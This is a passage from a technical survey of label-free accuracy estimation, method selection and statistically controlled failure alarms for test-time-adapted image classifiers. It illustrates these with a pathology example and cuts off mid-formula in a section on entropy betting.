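To test the choice of settings, Kim and colleagues varied one setting of Tent at a time and measured how far the chosen copy fell short of the best one. The average shortfall was 0.36 points on CIFAR-10-C, 1.34 on ImageNet-R and 0.62 on Camelyon17. The four Camelyon17 results listed beside that last figure average 0.84, but an appendix gives a shortfall of 0 instead of 0.85 for the choice of architecture, which would explain the lower average. With either value, the average shortfall on Camelyon17 is less than one point.

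Choosing the copy with the lowest entropy did much worse on Camelyon17, with an average shortfall of 32.29 points. When the candidates differed in learning rate, it chose a model 48.37 points below the best. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so that model was at most about 52% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%. One would expect rewarding confidence to fail this way. Another rule, IM, favors confident predictions spread across the classes and fell short by 23.52 points.

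On ImageNet-C, however, IM did better than source accuracy, with average shortfalls of 1.05 and 4.0 points respectively. Choosing Tent's learning rate by source accuracy gave a model 9.70 points below the best. Kim and colleagues explain that copies with very small learning rates, such as 0.00001, did not stay on the line.

Source accuracy may favor copies of the model that adaptation barely changed. With a tiny learning rate, Tent does little beyond replacing the normalization statistics, so it keeps most of its source accuracy but misses most of the benefit of training on the target. ETA and SAR had similar trouble with learning rates on ImageNet-C, where they fell short by 6.67 and 6.21 points. Before using this rule, an operator should therefore exclude settings that barely update the model, or check whether they lie on the same line as the others.

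To test whether estimated accuracy can guide the choice of method, Kim and colleagues used it to rank BN-Adapt, Tent, SHOT, ConjPL and ETA on CIFAR-10-C. The order matched the ranking by true accuracy. But choosing the wrong method would have made fairly little difference to accuracy. In the main estimation experiment, the five methods' average error rates ranged only from 15.14% to 16.87%, and the best three were within 0.3 points of each other. The comparison also left out the unadapted model, for which ALine's estimates are usually less accurate.

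### Networks without batch normalization

BN-Adapt and Tent did much to restore the line in networks with batch normalization. Kim and colleagues suggest that these networks are badly misaligned before adaptation because much of the shift shows up in their stored statistics, which also makes it easy to remove. Other networks may encode the shift across all their parameters, which makes it harder to remove through adaptation.

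Their comparison of unadapted networks on Gaussian noise fits this idea. The average similarity between source and target class means was 0.69 with batch normalization, 0.79 with no normalization and 0.94 with layer normalization, and the lines grew tighter in the same order. All three lines were looser than the line for networks with batch normalization after BN-Adapt, which had an $R^2$ of 0.99 for both accuracy and agreement.

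T3A is another test because it doesn't change the features and so should leave them misaligned. The line was indeed weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement.

For vision transformers, Kim and colleagues tested only SAR. Their ImageNet-C plots show that the $R^2$ for accuracy rose on eight corruptions and fell on seven. It rose from 0.32 to 0.83 on impulse noise but fell from 0.50 to 0.29 on defocus blur. Operators of vision transformers therefore can't count on adaptation to make ALine more reliable.

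### What an operator has to keep

Each model in the pool has to adapt to the target stream and also make predictions on source data, so a pool of ten takes at least ten times the computation of adapting one model. The pool can be copies of a single network adapted with different settings, which avoids training other architectures. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise, agreements between such copies had an $R^2$ of about 0.99 or higher for most of the settings that Kim and colleagues varied. With ETA on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, $R^2$ ranged from 0.75 to 0.95.

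The procedure also requires a small amount of labeled source data throughout deployment. Kim and colleagues repeated their estimates with random samples of the source data. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, 5% of the data gave almost the same precision as 50%. On ImageNet-C, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, 1% was enough to outperform the other estimators they tested. One percent of the Camelyon17 source test set is about 340 patches, which a vendor might be able to supply to a hospital even if it couldn't share its full training data.

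Three of the four researchers who introduced agreement-on-the-line also worked on this study, so an independent replication would strengthen the evidence. Jhawar and Wang cite the study in their 2026 paper, but the selectors they compare use the source model's outputs, not agreement between adapted models. A replication with correlated streams would be especially informative, since a balanced source sample might then misrepresent the model's performance on the target.

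## Estimating accuracy from one model's own outputs

Using the probabilities that a single model attaches to its answers takes less computation than using ALine's pool of models. If a tissue model is right about as often as its probabilities suggest, their average is an estimate of its accuracy.

### Average confidence and ATC

The simplest such estimator is average confidence, the mean probability that the model assigns to its top class on the target inputs. It equals accuracy if the model is calibrated on those inputs, but networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data.

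ATC, short for average thresholded confidence, is the estimator that Garg and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility proof. It gives each input a score $s(x)$, which can be the model's confidence or its negative entropy. On labeled source data, it finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of inputs scoring below $t$ equals the source error. The estimated target error is the share of target inputs below the same threshold:

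$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim P_s}\big(s(x)<t\big)=R_{P_s}(h),\qquad \widehat R_{P_t}(h)=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim P_t}\big(s(x)<t\big).$$

ATC uses only the number of inputs below the threshold, so they don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong. Without target labels, ATC has to assume that this number still matches the number of errors after the shift.

Suppose a tissue model has confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 on ten source patches and gets two of them wrong. A threshold of 0.75 puts two patches below it, matching the number of errors. On ten target patches, the model has confidences of 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.55 and gets four wrong. Adaptation then doubles every logit, which lowers entropy without changing any answer.

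| Patches | True accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ATC's estimate of accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80 | 87 | 80 |
| Target, before adaptation | 60 | 77 | 50 |
| Target, after adaptation | 60 | 87 | 80 |

Both estimators now give the adapted model the same accuracy on the target as the original model had on the source. Tent's entropy objective depends only on predictions, so it doesn't prevent this. Refitting the threshold on the adapted model's source outputs would solve the problem if adaptation had sharpened source and target outputs equally. But Tent lowers entropy on target batches, so confidence may rise more on the target than on the source.

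Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and language benchmarks. However, they assume that the classifier is fixed, and adaptation changes it.

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) measured how far average confidence can be from actual accuracy, even with a temperature correction. When Tent adapted separately to each CIFAR-100-C corruption, the estimate was off by an average of 17.3 percentage points. When Tent ran through all 15 corruptions without a reset, its accuracy fell while its confidence rose, and the average error reached 58.3 points.

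### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found a case in which a single agreement rate can indicate accuracy (*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, 2021). When separately trained copies of one network are each 90% accurate, they tend to agree on about 90% of inputs, so their disagreement rate nearly equals their error rate.

Nakkiran and Bansal had already observed this for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found that it almost holds when both networks train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of training examples. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so networks that disagreed on 10% of examples typically had an error of 10% to 13%.

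For example, suppose 80% of all possible training runs would classify a certain kind of patch as tumor. Two random runs disagree on such a patch with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=32\%$. If 80% of these patches really contain tumor, a random run is wrong with probability $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8$, also 32%. The two rates match because the true label has the same distribution as the prediction of another training run.

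In general, let $q_k(x)$ be the share of runs that assign input $x$ to class $k$. The required condition is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y=k \mid q_k(X)=q\big)=q \quad\text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q.$$

This condition requires the whole set of runs, called an ensemble, to be calibrated, not each network individually. Jiang and colleagues proved that under this condition the expected disagreement equals the expected error, and that a weaker version aggregated over classes is enough. They didn't prove that training produces calibrated ensembles, though their experiments suggest it often does on source data.

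The theorem also applies to shifted data if the ensemble is calibrated on that data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a dataset with the same seven classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except on the shifts from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs.

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the theorem assumes most of what an operator wants to know. Expected disagreement is the ensemble's prediction of its own error, so the theorem amounts to the claim that a calibrated ensemble predicts its error correctly. In one of their examples, a class has a true probability of 70% but the model gives it 20%. If 20% of runs predict that class, two runs disagree with probability 32%, but each is wrong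 with probability 62%.

The calibration error bounds the gap between disagreement and error, but measuring it on the target requires the labels that the method is meant to do without. Jiang and colleagues added this circularity as a caveat to the final version of their paper. An operator also cannot assume that calibration carries over from the source. Kirsch and Gal found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on source data, so the estimate is least reliable when the estimated error is high.

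### AETTA: comparing a model with its dropout copies

An operator who adapts one model has no independent training runs to compare. AETTA instead uses dropout copies, which are versions of the adapted model with random parts of its internal outputs switched off. It takes five steps for each batch before the model adapts to it.

1. Predict the batch with the full adapted model.
2. Predict it again with $N=10$ dropout copies, and compute the average share of predictions that differ from the full model's. Call this $\mathrm{PDD}$, for prediction disagreement with dropouts.
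3. Average the copies' class probabilities over the whole batch, and compute the entropy $E$ of this average. Its maximum is $\log K$ for $K$ classes, which it reaches when the predictions are spread evenly.
4. Estimate the error as
$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}=\left(\frac{E}{\log K}\right)^{-\alpha}\mathrm{PDD},\qquad \alpha=3.$$
5. Smooth the estimate with a moving average over batches.

The factor in front of $\mathrm{PDD}$ corrects for overconfident collapse, in which the copies agree with one another because they all mostly predict the same few classes. Suppose the copies of a tissue model disagree with it on 10% of patches. If the average prediction is half tumor and half healthy, the estimated error is 10%. If it is 80% tumor, the factor is 2.7 and the estimate rises to 27%.

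The correction assumes balanced classes, much like SHOT's term for spreading predictions out, but the batch may really be 80% tumor. At a hospital where 5% of patches contain tumor, an accurate model whose average prediction matched that rate would have a factor of about 43. Disagreement on just 1% of patches would then produce an estimated error of 43%. The correction can also leave the estimate too low. If every copy gives the same answers as the full model, $\mathrm{PDD}$ is zero, and the estimate stays at zero whatever the factor.

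AETTA's first theorem states that expected $\mathrm{PDD}$ equals expected error under two assumptions. The first is the calibration condition above. The second is that the adapted model and its dropout copies behave like independent training runs. The second assumption is hard to believe because the copies share all their weights, so a mistake built into those weights can appear in every copy.

A second theorem allows one overconfident class. When a share $q$ of runs predict that class, it is correct with probability $aq$, where $a\le1$. For the other classes, the probability is $bq$, where $b\ge1$. The error is then $b\,\mathrm{PDD}-C$, where $C$ depends on how often the runs favor the overconfident class. Lee and colleagues drop $C$ because they can't measure it, which raises the estimated error. They replace $b$ with the entropy factor, which they chose because it worked in experiments,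 so the theorem doesn't guarantee the final formula.

AETTA was tested with six adaptation methods: Tent, EATA, SAR, CoTTA, RoTTA and SoTTA, which trains on confident inputs balanced across classes. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points. "Separate" means the model adapted to each corruption from scratch, and "continual" means it adapted to all 15 in a row.

| Test | Source accuracy | Average confidence | Disagreement between successive versions | Adversarial perturbation | AETTA |
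|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, separate | 17.66 | 6.37 | 18.52 | 21.83 | 5.05 |
| CIFAR-100-C, separate | 29.96 | 25.40 | 44.94 | 19.91 | 8.63 |
| ImageNet-C, separate | 28.69 | 21.73 | 65.35 | 15.45 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10-C, continual | 14.04 | 15.27 | 23.87 | 20.45 | 6.00 |
| CIFAR-100-C, continual | 22.32 | 40.71 | 54.41 | 17.16 | 5.74 |
| ImageNet-C, continual | 26.15 | 19.71 | 66.93 | 15.18 | 9.24 |

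The adversarial method measures agreement between the source and adapted models on deliberately altered inputs, but its designers meant it to estimate the source model's accuracy. Comparing successive versions of one model also departs from the theory, because an update changes few predictions. These weak baselines inflate AETTA's reported average advantage of 19.8 points in accuracy. Its average advantage over the best alternative in each row is 7.3 points.

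That is still a substantial improvement, and the errors on CIFAR are close to what random variation between batches would produce. Each comparison used a batch of 64 images, so even someone who knew that a model's long-run accuracy was exactly 80% would misjudge its accuracy on a single batch by about 4 points on average.

AETTA's estimates were worse than those of other methods for some combinations of adaptation method and dataset. When EATA was adapted separately to each CIFAR-100-C corruption, AETTA was off by 20.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the adversarial method. When SoTTA was adapted to the continual ImageNet-C stream, AETTA was off by 19.2 points, compared with 14.3 when source accuracy was used as the estimate.

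### Resetting when estimated accuracy falls

Lee and colleagues also used the estimate to decide when to reset the adapted model to the source model. Their rule triggers a reset if the five latest accuracy estimates are lower than the five before them, or if an estimate falls below a floor such as 20%. They compared it with other rules, including one that was given the times when the corruption changed and reset the model then. The table gives the change in accuracy from adding resets, in percentage points.

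| Reset rule | Tent | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | RoTTA | SoTTA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AETTA's estimates | +36.79 | +48.64 | −5.66 | +1.64 | −6.03 | −4.97 | +11.73 |
| At each change of corruption | +38.93 | +22.17 | −3.25 | +1.51 | −7.63 | +0.68 | +8.74 |
| After every batch | +33.58 | +51.28 | −7.00 | +1.65 | −22.57 | −26.40 | +5.09 |

AETTA's rule beat the informed rule by 3 points on average, which is impressive because the informed rule relies on knowing when conditions change, and an operator rarely knows this. A model can also fail partway through a corruption, and the informed rule doesn't act until the next corruption begins.

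However, the advantage comes entirely from EATA. Averaged over the other five methods, the informed rule gained 6.0 points and AETTA's rule gained 4.4. AETTA's rule lowered the accuracy of SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA by 5 to 6 points each, probably by discarding useful adaptation. The rule is therefore most valuable for methods prone to collapse. It also has no stated limit on unnecessary resets, unlike alarms with a controlled false-alarm rate.

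### Choosing a method before adapting

AETTA estimates the accuracy of a model that has already adapted. MORPHEUS, by Danilowski, Murphy and colleagues (2026), predicts the accuracy of each adaptation method before adapting, then runs only the one it predicts will do best. It passes the target data through the source model once and records either the average entropy or five measures of how the features are arranged, such as how closely they cluster by predicted class. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts each method's accuracy from these numbers.

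Training the random forest requires labels, because the operator has to measure every candidate's accuracy on several shifts. Those shifts must resemble the shift at test time.

Danilowski and colleagues tested nine methods on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, training the predictor on some corruptions and testing it on others. The entropy version averaged 65.1% accuracy and the feature version 64.1%, up from 54.7% without adaptation. But always using a single method, SPA, gave 65.2%. (The paper's text gives the entropy version 63.2% and calls it the best overall, which contradicts its own table.)

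A selector could add little in this test. SPA was best on 13 of the 15 corruptions, and choosing the best method every time would have gained only about half a point over always using SPA. An operator with labeled results from a few corruptions could probably have found SPA without a random forest. MORPHEUS did avoid severe failures such as SAR's on reduced contrast, where SAR averaged 18.1% accuracy and the entropy version of MORPHEUS reached 60.3%.

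The feature version predicted accuracy better than the entropy version, with a typical error of 5.4 points compared with 8.6, but it chose worse methods. Choosing well depends on ranking the candidates correctly, and a predictor can estimate their general level of accuracy well but still rank the top two in the wrong order. MORPHEUS also can't respond when only the order of the images changes, as Jhawar and Wang showed.

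### Choosing settings after adapting

With more computation, an operator can run all the candidates and compare their outputs. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, did this to choose settings within each method. On five datasets, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, plus eight more configurations for EATA and SAR.

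They compared five ways to choose a model without target labels. The first three were source accuracy, accuracy on a different labeled benchmark, and low entropy. The fourth, consistency, favors models that give similar predictions for altered copies of an image. The fifth, neighborhood density, favors models that place target images close to others with similar predictions. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen models on CIFAR-100-C, where the source model scored 53.55%. AdaContrast trains the network to give altered copies of an image similar features and predictions.

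| Method | Source accuracy | Other benchmark | Entropy | Consistency | Density | 100 target labels | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 59.93 | 59.56 | 5.32 | 59.56 | 40.78 | 59.17 | 60.16 |
| EATA | 61.78 | 61.86 | 21.01 | 58.60 | 39.40 | 61.95 | 62.44 |
| SAR | 59.47 | 45.65 | 11.68 | 48.75 | 58.26 | 59.26 | 60.01 |
| AdaContrast | 64.43 | 63.70 | 63.69 | 37.97 | 64.43 | 64.43 | 64.43 |
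| MEMO | 60.66 | 61.08 | 61.03 | 59.32 | 60.66 | 60.87 | 61.28 |

Choosing Tent's settings by entropy produced a model with 5.32% accuracy, because the settings that lower entropy most also cause collapse. Consistency failed in the same way for AdaContrast, which trains on a similar objective. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing settings by a statistic that the method doesn't optimize: consistency for Tent, EATA and SAR, and density for AdaContrast and MEMO. Settings chosen this way usually gave accuracy within a few points of the best. MEMO was safe under every selection rule because it resets after each image, but it ran about ten times slower than the other methods.

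Settings were harder to choose on longer streams. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C data ten times, Tent reached 28.68% accuracy with settings chosen on another benchmark and 60.36% with the best settings. Selecting by density matched the best choice for AdaContrast on a single pass through CIFAR-100-C, but on the repeated ImageNet-R stream it gave a model with 7.43% accuracy.

Selecting models by source accuracy reliably excluded collapsed models but often missed the best one. On ImageNet-C, where Kim and colleagues had similar trouble, it yielded an EATA model with 28.87% accuracy when 35.98% was available.

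Even with the best settings, an adaptation method can do worse than the source model. On DomainNet-126, the source model scored 54.71%, and only AdaContrast beat it when each method used its best settings. Any selection procedure should therefore include the option of not adapting.

Labeling 100 random target images usually led to settings within one point of the best. A sample that small can misjudge one model's accuracy by several points, but every candidate is tested on the same images, so much of the sampling error cancels in the comparison. If a laboratory can have a pathologist label 100 patches, this is probably a better way to choose settings than any of the label-free statistics.

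## Alarms with a controlled false-alarm rate

Label-free accuracy estimates usually come without a stated chance of being badly wrong. If an estimate drops from 88% to 84%, the operator has to guess whether the model is failing or the estimate is noisy. Taking a healthy model offline to label new data and retrain it is expensive, so statistical alarms fix in advance the probability that a healthy model will ever trigger one.

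### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose a hospital tests every day whether its tissue model's error has risen, using a test with a 10% false-alarm rate. If each test uses only that day's patches, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If each test uses all the patches so far, successive tests share data, so the chance grows more slowly. But an ordinary lower confidence bound lies a fixed number of standard errors below the average measured error, and with enough checks, random variation will eventually push that bound above the true error.

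Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checking with random draws that equaled 1 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. They computed a 90% lower bound on the mean at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. The ordinary bound stayed within its 10% error rate when they checked it once, but when they checked it at every sample size, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

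One remedy is to split the 10% among the checks, with half for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. Each check's share then shrinks so fast that the bound stops tightening. In this simulation, with a check every 25 draws, the bound would stay 11 or 12 percentage points below the average however much data arrived.

A confidence sequence solves the problem with a series of bounds $L_1, L_2, \dots$ that hold together:

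$$\mathbb{P}\big(\bar R_t \ge L_t \text{ for every } t\ge 1\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Here $\bar R_t$ is the running test risk, meaning the average risk over the stream so far, and $\delta$ is the chance that any of the bounds is ever wrong.

One way to build such a sequence is to treat the test as a betting game. A bettor starts with one unit of play money and bets that the tissue model's error is above 10%. Each wrong prediction by the model multiplies the money by 2.8, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.8. If the error is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is $0.1\times2.8+0.9\times0.8=1$, so the game is fair. A bettor who plans to stop at 10 units then leaves with at most one unit on average, so the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds no matter how often anyone checks the money. If the error has risen to 30%, the money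 typically grows by about 16% per patch and reaches 10 units after about 15 patches.

If the bettor plays the same kind of game against every possible error rate, the lowest rate against which they haven't yet reached 10 units is a lower bound on the true rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds of this type when the risk is constant. For a risk that drifts, they use a different confidence sequence, the conjugate-mixture empirical Bernstein bound, which covers the running average and is tighter when the losses vary little.

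### The test with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that true labels arrive after the predictions, perhaps with a delay. Before deployment, they use a labeled source sample to compute an upper bound $U$ on the source risk. During deployment, they update $L_t$ and raise an alarm as soon as

$$L_t > U+\epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase in risk that the operator will tolerate.

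For the proof, suppose the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance. If both bounds hold, $L_t$ is at most the running risk, which is at most the source risk plus the tolerance, which is at most $U+\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$, so there is no alarm. So a false alarm can happen only if at least one bound fails. If the source bound fails with probability at most $\delta_S$ and the confidence sequence with probability at most $\delta_T$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. The test works for any model and any kind of shift, as long as the loss is bounded and the observations are independent.

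Changes that do little harm do not set off the test's alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 points. They then applied three corruptions: motion blur, zigzag lines and a shift in the digit's position. Only the shift consistently set off the alarm, although it arguably disturbs a human reader least.

The margins add up, though. Suppose a tissue model has 10% error on 1,000 labeled source patches. With $\delta_S=0.025$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives an upper bound of 14.3% on the source error. If the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm goes off only when the lower bound on the target error exceeds 19.3%, almost double the measured source error.

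Averaging over the whole stream also delays the alarm. If the tissue model runs at 10% error for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, the running error takes another 303 batches to pass 19.3%, before allowing for sampling error. After 10,000 batches at 10%, it takes about 3,030.

An operator can shorten this delay by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, which now ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps, or just 100 steps when $\delta=1\%$. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a method of this kind, whose expected delay is shorter when the rise in loss is larger.

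### Replacing the labels with warning flags

Test-time adaptation is harder to monitor because the labels are missing and the model keeps changing. Schirmer and colleagues handle the changing model by comparing the running risk of the adapted models $h_1,\dots,h_t$ with the source risk of the original model $h_0$. The confidence sequence already allows the risk to vary over time, whether the inputs or the model caused the change.

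The monitor has no labels, so it uses a loss proxy, a quantity that stands in for the loss and can be computed without them. Here the proxy is the model's uncertainty, which is one minus the probability the model assigns to its top class. When the uncertainty on an input exceeds a threshold $\lambda_k$, the monitor flags the model's prediction as a likely mistake.

For the 0-1 loss, let $q_k$ be the share of inputs in batch $k$ that the monitor flags. Let $\mathrm{FP}_k$ be the share that it flags although the prediction is correct, and $\mathrm{FN}_k$ the share that it leaves unflagged although the prediction is wrong. Strictly, these are probabilities under the batch's distribution. Removing the false flags from all flags and adding the missed errors gives the error, so averaging over the stream gives

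$$\bar R_t=\bar q_t-\overline{\mathrm{FP}}_t+\overline{\mathrm{FN}}_t.$$

An operator can count the flags but can't see the other two terms without target labels. Schirmer and colleagues therefore make an assumption about them, which they call Assumption 1:

$$\overline{\mathrm{FP}}_t\ \le\ \mathrm{FP}_0+\overline{\mathrm{FN}}_t \quad\text{for every } t\ge1.$$

Here $\mathrm{FP}_0$ is the share of source inputs that the monitor flags although the source model is right about them, which the operator can estimate from labeled source data. Substituting the assumption into the equation for the error gives

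$$\bar R_t\ \ge\ \bar q_t-\mathrm{FP}_0.$$

For example, if the monitor flags 40% of target patches, and 8% of source patches were flagged even though the model's predictions for them were correct, the target error is at least 32%. The alarm then subtracts a correction for sampling error and compares the result with $U+\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$, as in the labeled test.

For the 0-1 loss, Assumption 1 is equivalent to the bound, since the same equation also derives the assumption from the bound. The proof therefore doesn't derive the bound from a weaker property of the model. It does show operators that the bound holds only if false flags on the target exceed those on the source by no more than the missed errors.

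For continuous losses such as the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label), the monitor counts a loss as high if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The lower bound must then be multiplied by $\tau$, which loosens it. To recover some sensitivity, Schirmer and colleagues test whether high losses have become more common instead of whether the average loss has risen.

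### Refitting the threshold

As with ATC, a fixed threshold would soon stop working because adaptation changes the model's confidence. Schirmer and colleagues therefore refit it after every update.

1. Adapt the model to the new target batch.
2. Run the adapted model on the labeled source sample and find which of its predictions are wrong.
3. Choose the threshold $\lambda_k$ that best separates wrong from correct predictions, as measured by the F1 score, which penalizes both false flags and missed errors.
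4. Apply this threshold to the target batch, count the flags and update the lower bound.

This works if a level of uncertainty that indicates a mistake on source data also indicates one on target data. The adapted model should tend to be less certain when it is wrong, but it doesn't have to be calibrated.

Refitting takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 source images and target batches of 32, the model processes about 31 source images for every target image. Schirmer and colleagues found that 100 source images worked almost as well, though the alarm came slightly later when the shift was gradual. They also report little effect on $U$, which is surprising because Hoeffding's inequality adds 13.6 points to the source error with 100 labels, compared with 4.3 with 1,000. They may have used the smaller sample only to refit the thresholds.

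### How the alarm performed

In the main experiments, Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000 labeled source images, a tolerance of 5 points and a total false-alarm budget of 0.2. Most of that budget, 0.175, went to the target bound. They monitored Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT on four streams:

- **ImageNet without any shift.** The alarm stayed silent, as it should.
- **ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5.** The alarm went off within 25 batches for every method, which is at most 800 images.
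- **Yearbook**, a set of American school portraits in which the models classify gender after training on photographs from 1930 to 1969. The error on later photographs exceeded the limit, and the alarm detected this for every method.
- **FMoW-Time**, satellite images from 2015 to 2017 for models trained on earlier years. The error rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance, and the alarm stayed silent.

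On a separate stream in which noise gradually increased, the label-free bound closely followed the bound computed with true labels. A naive alarm that used the model's uncertainty directly in place of the loss did much worse. It missed the failure in three of four cases on the gradual stream and for every method on Yearbook. It also raised a false alarm for CoTTA on unshifted ImageNet.

Schirmer and colleagues also caused a collapse by running Tent with a learning rate of 0.1 on mildly noisy images. They raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the noise alone would not set off the alarm. After a few steps the model put every image in the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards.

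The monitor catches collapse even though it relies on confidence and a collapsed model can be very confident, probably because it also uses source labels. A collapsed model gets nearly every source image wrong, so the refitted threshold flags nearly everything. This suggests that the alarm is good at catching updates that ruin the model everywhere, but is weaker evidence that it can catch failures that affect only the target.

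The alarm worked less well with T3A and STAD, which adapt only the last layer, because the bound became so loose that the alarm failed even under severe shift. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to how these methods rescale their class prototypes, which makes the uncertainty nearly the same for every input at first. Using each input's distance to the nearest prototype instead gave tighter bounds, but an operator would need to know before deployment that the usual proxy was unsuitable.

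When the unadapted source model ran on severity-5 noise, the false flags exceeded the limit in Assumption 1 throughout the stream. The monitor refits its threshold only when the model changes, so it kept a threshold that no longer suited the data. The error had risen, so an alarm would have been correct, but the guarantee no longer applied. An operator who also runs the source model as a baseline therefore can't rely on this monitor for both models.

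### What silence does not show

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. The table shows three targets for a tissue model. The model's source error is 10%, and the alarm limit is 19.3%. As before, the monitor flags 8% of source patches even though the model's predictions for them are correct. All figures in the table are percentages of target patches, before any correction for sampling.

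| Target | Flagged and wrong | Flagged but correct | Wrong but not flagged | True error | Lower bound | Assumption 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hesitates where it is wrong | 28 | 12 | 5 | 33 | 32 | Holds | Correct alarm |
| Model is confidently wrong | 4 | 8 | 36 | 40 | 4 | Holds | Missed failure |
| Model hesitates but is usually right | 4 | 36 | 2 | 6 | 32 | Fails | False alarm |

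In the second row, the new stain makes tumors look like healthy tissue, so the model misses them with high confidence. The error is 40%, but the lower bound is only 4%. Assumption 1 still holds, because missed errors make its inequality easier to satisfy. Showing that the assumption holds therefore doesn't show that the alarm will catch a failure. In the third row, the stain lowers the model's confidence without making it wrong, which sets off a false alarm.

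No label-free proxy can remove this problem entirely. The two hospitals with identical slides and opposite diagnoses give an alarm the same input, so it is equally likely to go off at both. If that chance is at most 20% where the model is 90% accurate, it is also at most 20% where the model is wrong on 90% of slides.

An operator can't check Assumption 1 during deployment, because counting false flags and missed errors requires target labels. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave label-free warnings of violations to future work. Using labels, they found that the assumption held in most of their tests. The exceptions were the unadapted model and the start of some streams, where the violations were slight. The sampling correction is largest at the start, so it may offset those slight violations.

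A small violation would weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the false flags exceed the limit by one percentage point, the lower bound can be one point too high. An alarm with a 5-point tolerance then behaves like one with a 4-point tolerance, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds for increases of up to 4 points.

The guarantee also requires the samples in the stream to be independent. Schirmer and colleagues shuffled their test samples. If a camera trap repeatedly photographs one deer that the model is uncertain about, the monitor counts every flag as separate evidence, which could set off a false alarm.

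### Predicting errors with a separate model

The label-free bound builds on *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), which monitors a model that doesn't change and trains a second model to predict its errors. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task if the mistakes are concentrated in a recognizable group. The error predictor only has to rank inputs well enough to separate large errors from small ones.

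Amoukou and colleagues assume that the share of false flags on the target never exceeds the share on the source, $\overline{\mathrm{FP}}_t\le\mathrm{FP}_0$. This is stricter than Assumption 1, which also allows for missed errors. In the first row of the table, the share of false flags rises from 8% to 12%, so the stricter assumption fails while Assumption 1 holds. When they checked their assumption with labels, it held only about half the time, although the target's share often exceeded the source's by less than one percentage point.

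Their largest test on natural shifts used American census data. They trained a model on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The alarm caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Feeding the predicted errors directly into the labeled test caught 1% of the harmful shifts, and 19% of those alarms were false.

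A low false-alarm rate implies little about missed failures, since even the better alarm missed more than half of the harmful cases. These results also come from a more sensitive version of the test, which checks for a rise only in the large errors that the predictor flags. This version could raise an alarm when the model is no worse, if the number of large errors stayed the same but they became easier to flag.

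Detectron, a more sensitive detector, trains a new classifier to match the model on source data and disagree with it on the target, and treats strong disagreement as a sign of harm. On 8,593 records from a health survey, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts, while Amoukou and colleagues' alarm caught 74%. But 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% for the other method. Detectron may still be the better choice where a missed failure is far worse than an unnecessary inspection.

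Schirmer and colleagues also tried the earlier bound on adapted models, using uncertainty in place of the error predictor. The bound raised a false alarm for CoTTA on unshifted ImageNet and failed to detect the severe noise for three of the five models tested. The original method was not designed for models that change, so these results mainly show why monitoring TTA required a new procedure.

### Betting on entropy

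*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses the betting game to detect changes in entropy and to guide adaptation. Its method, POEM, records the distribution of the source model's entropy on held-out source inputs, which don't need labels. It then converts the entropy of each target prediction into its position $u_j$ in that distribution, so a position of 0.9 means the entropy is higher than 90% of source entropies. If nothing has changed, these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

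The bettor's money after input $j$ is

$$S_j=S_{j-1}\big(1+\epsilon_j(u_j-0.5)\big),\qquad S_0=1,$$

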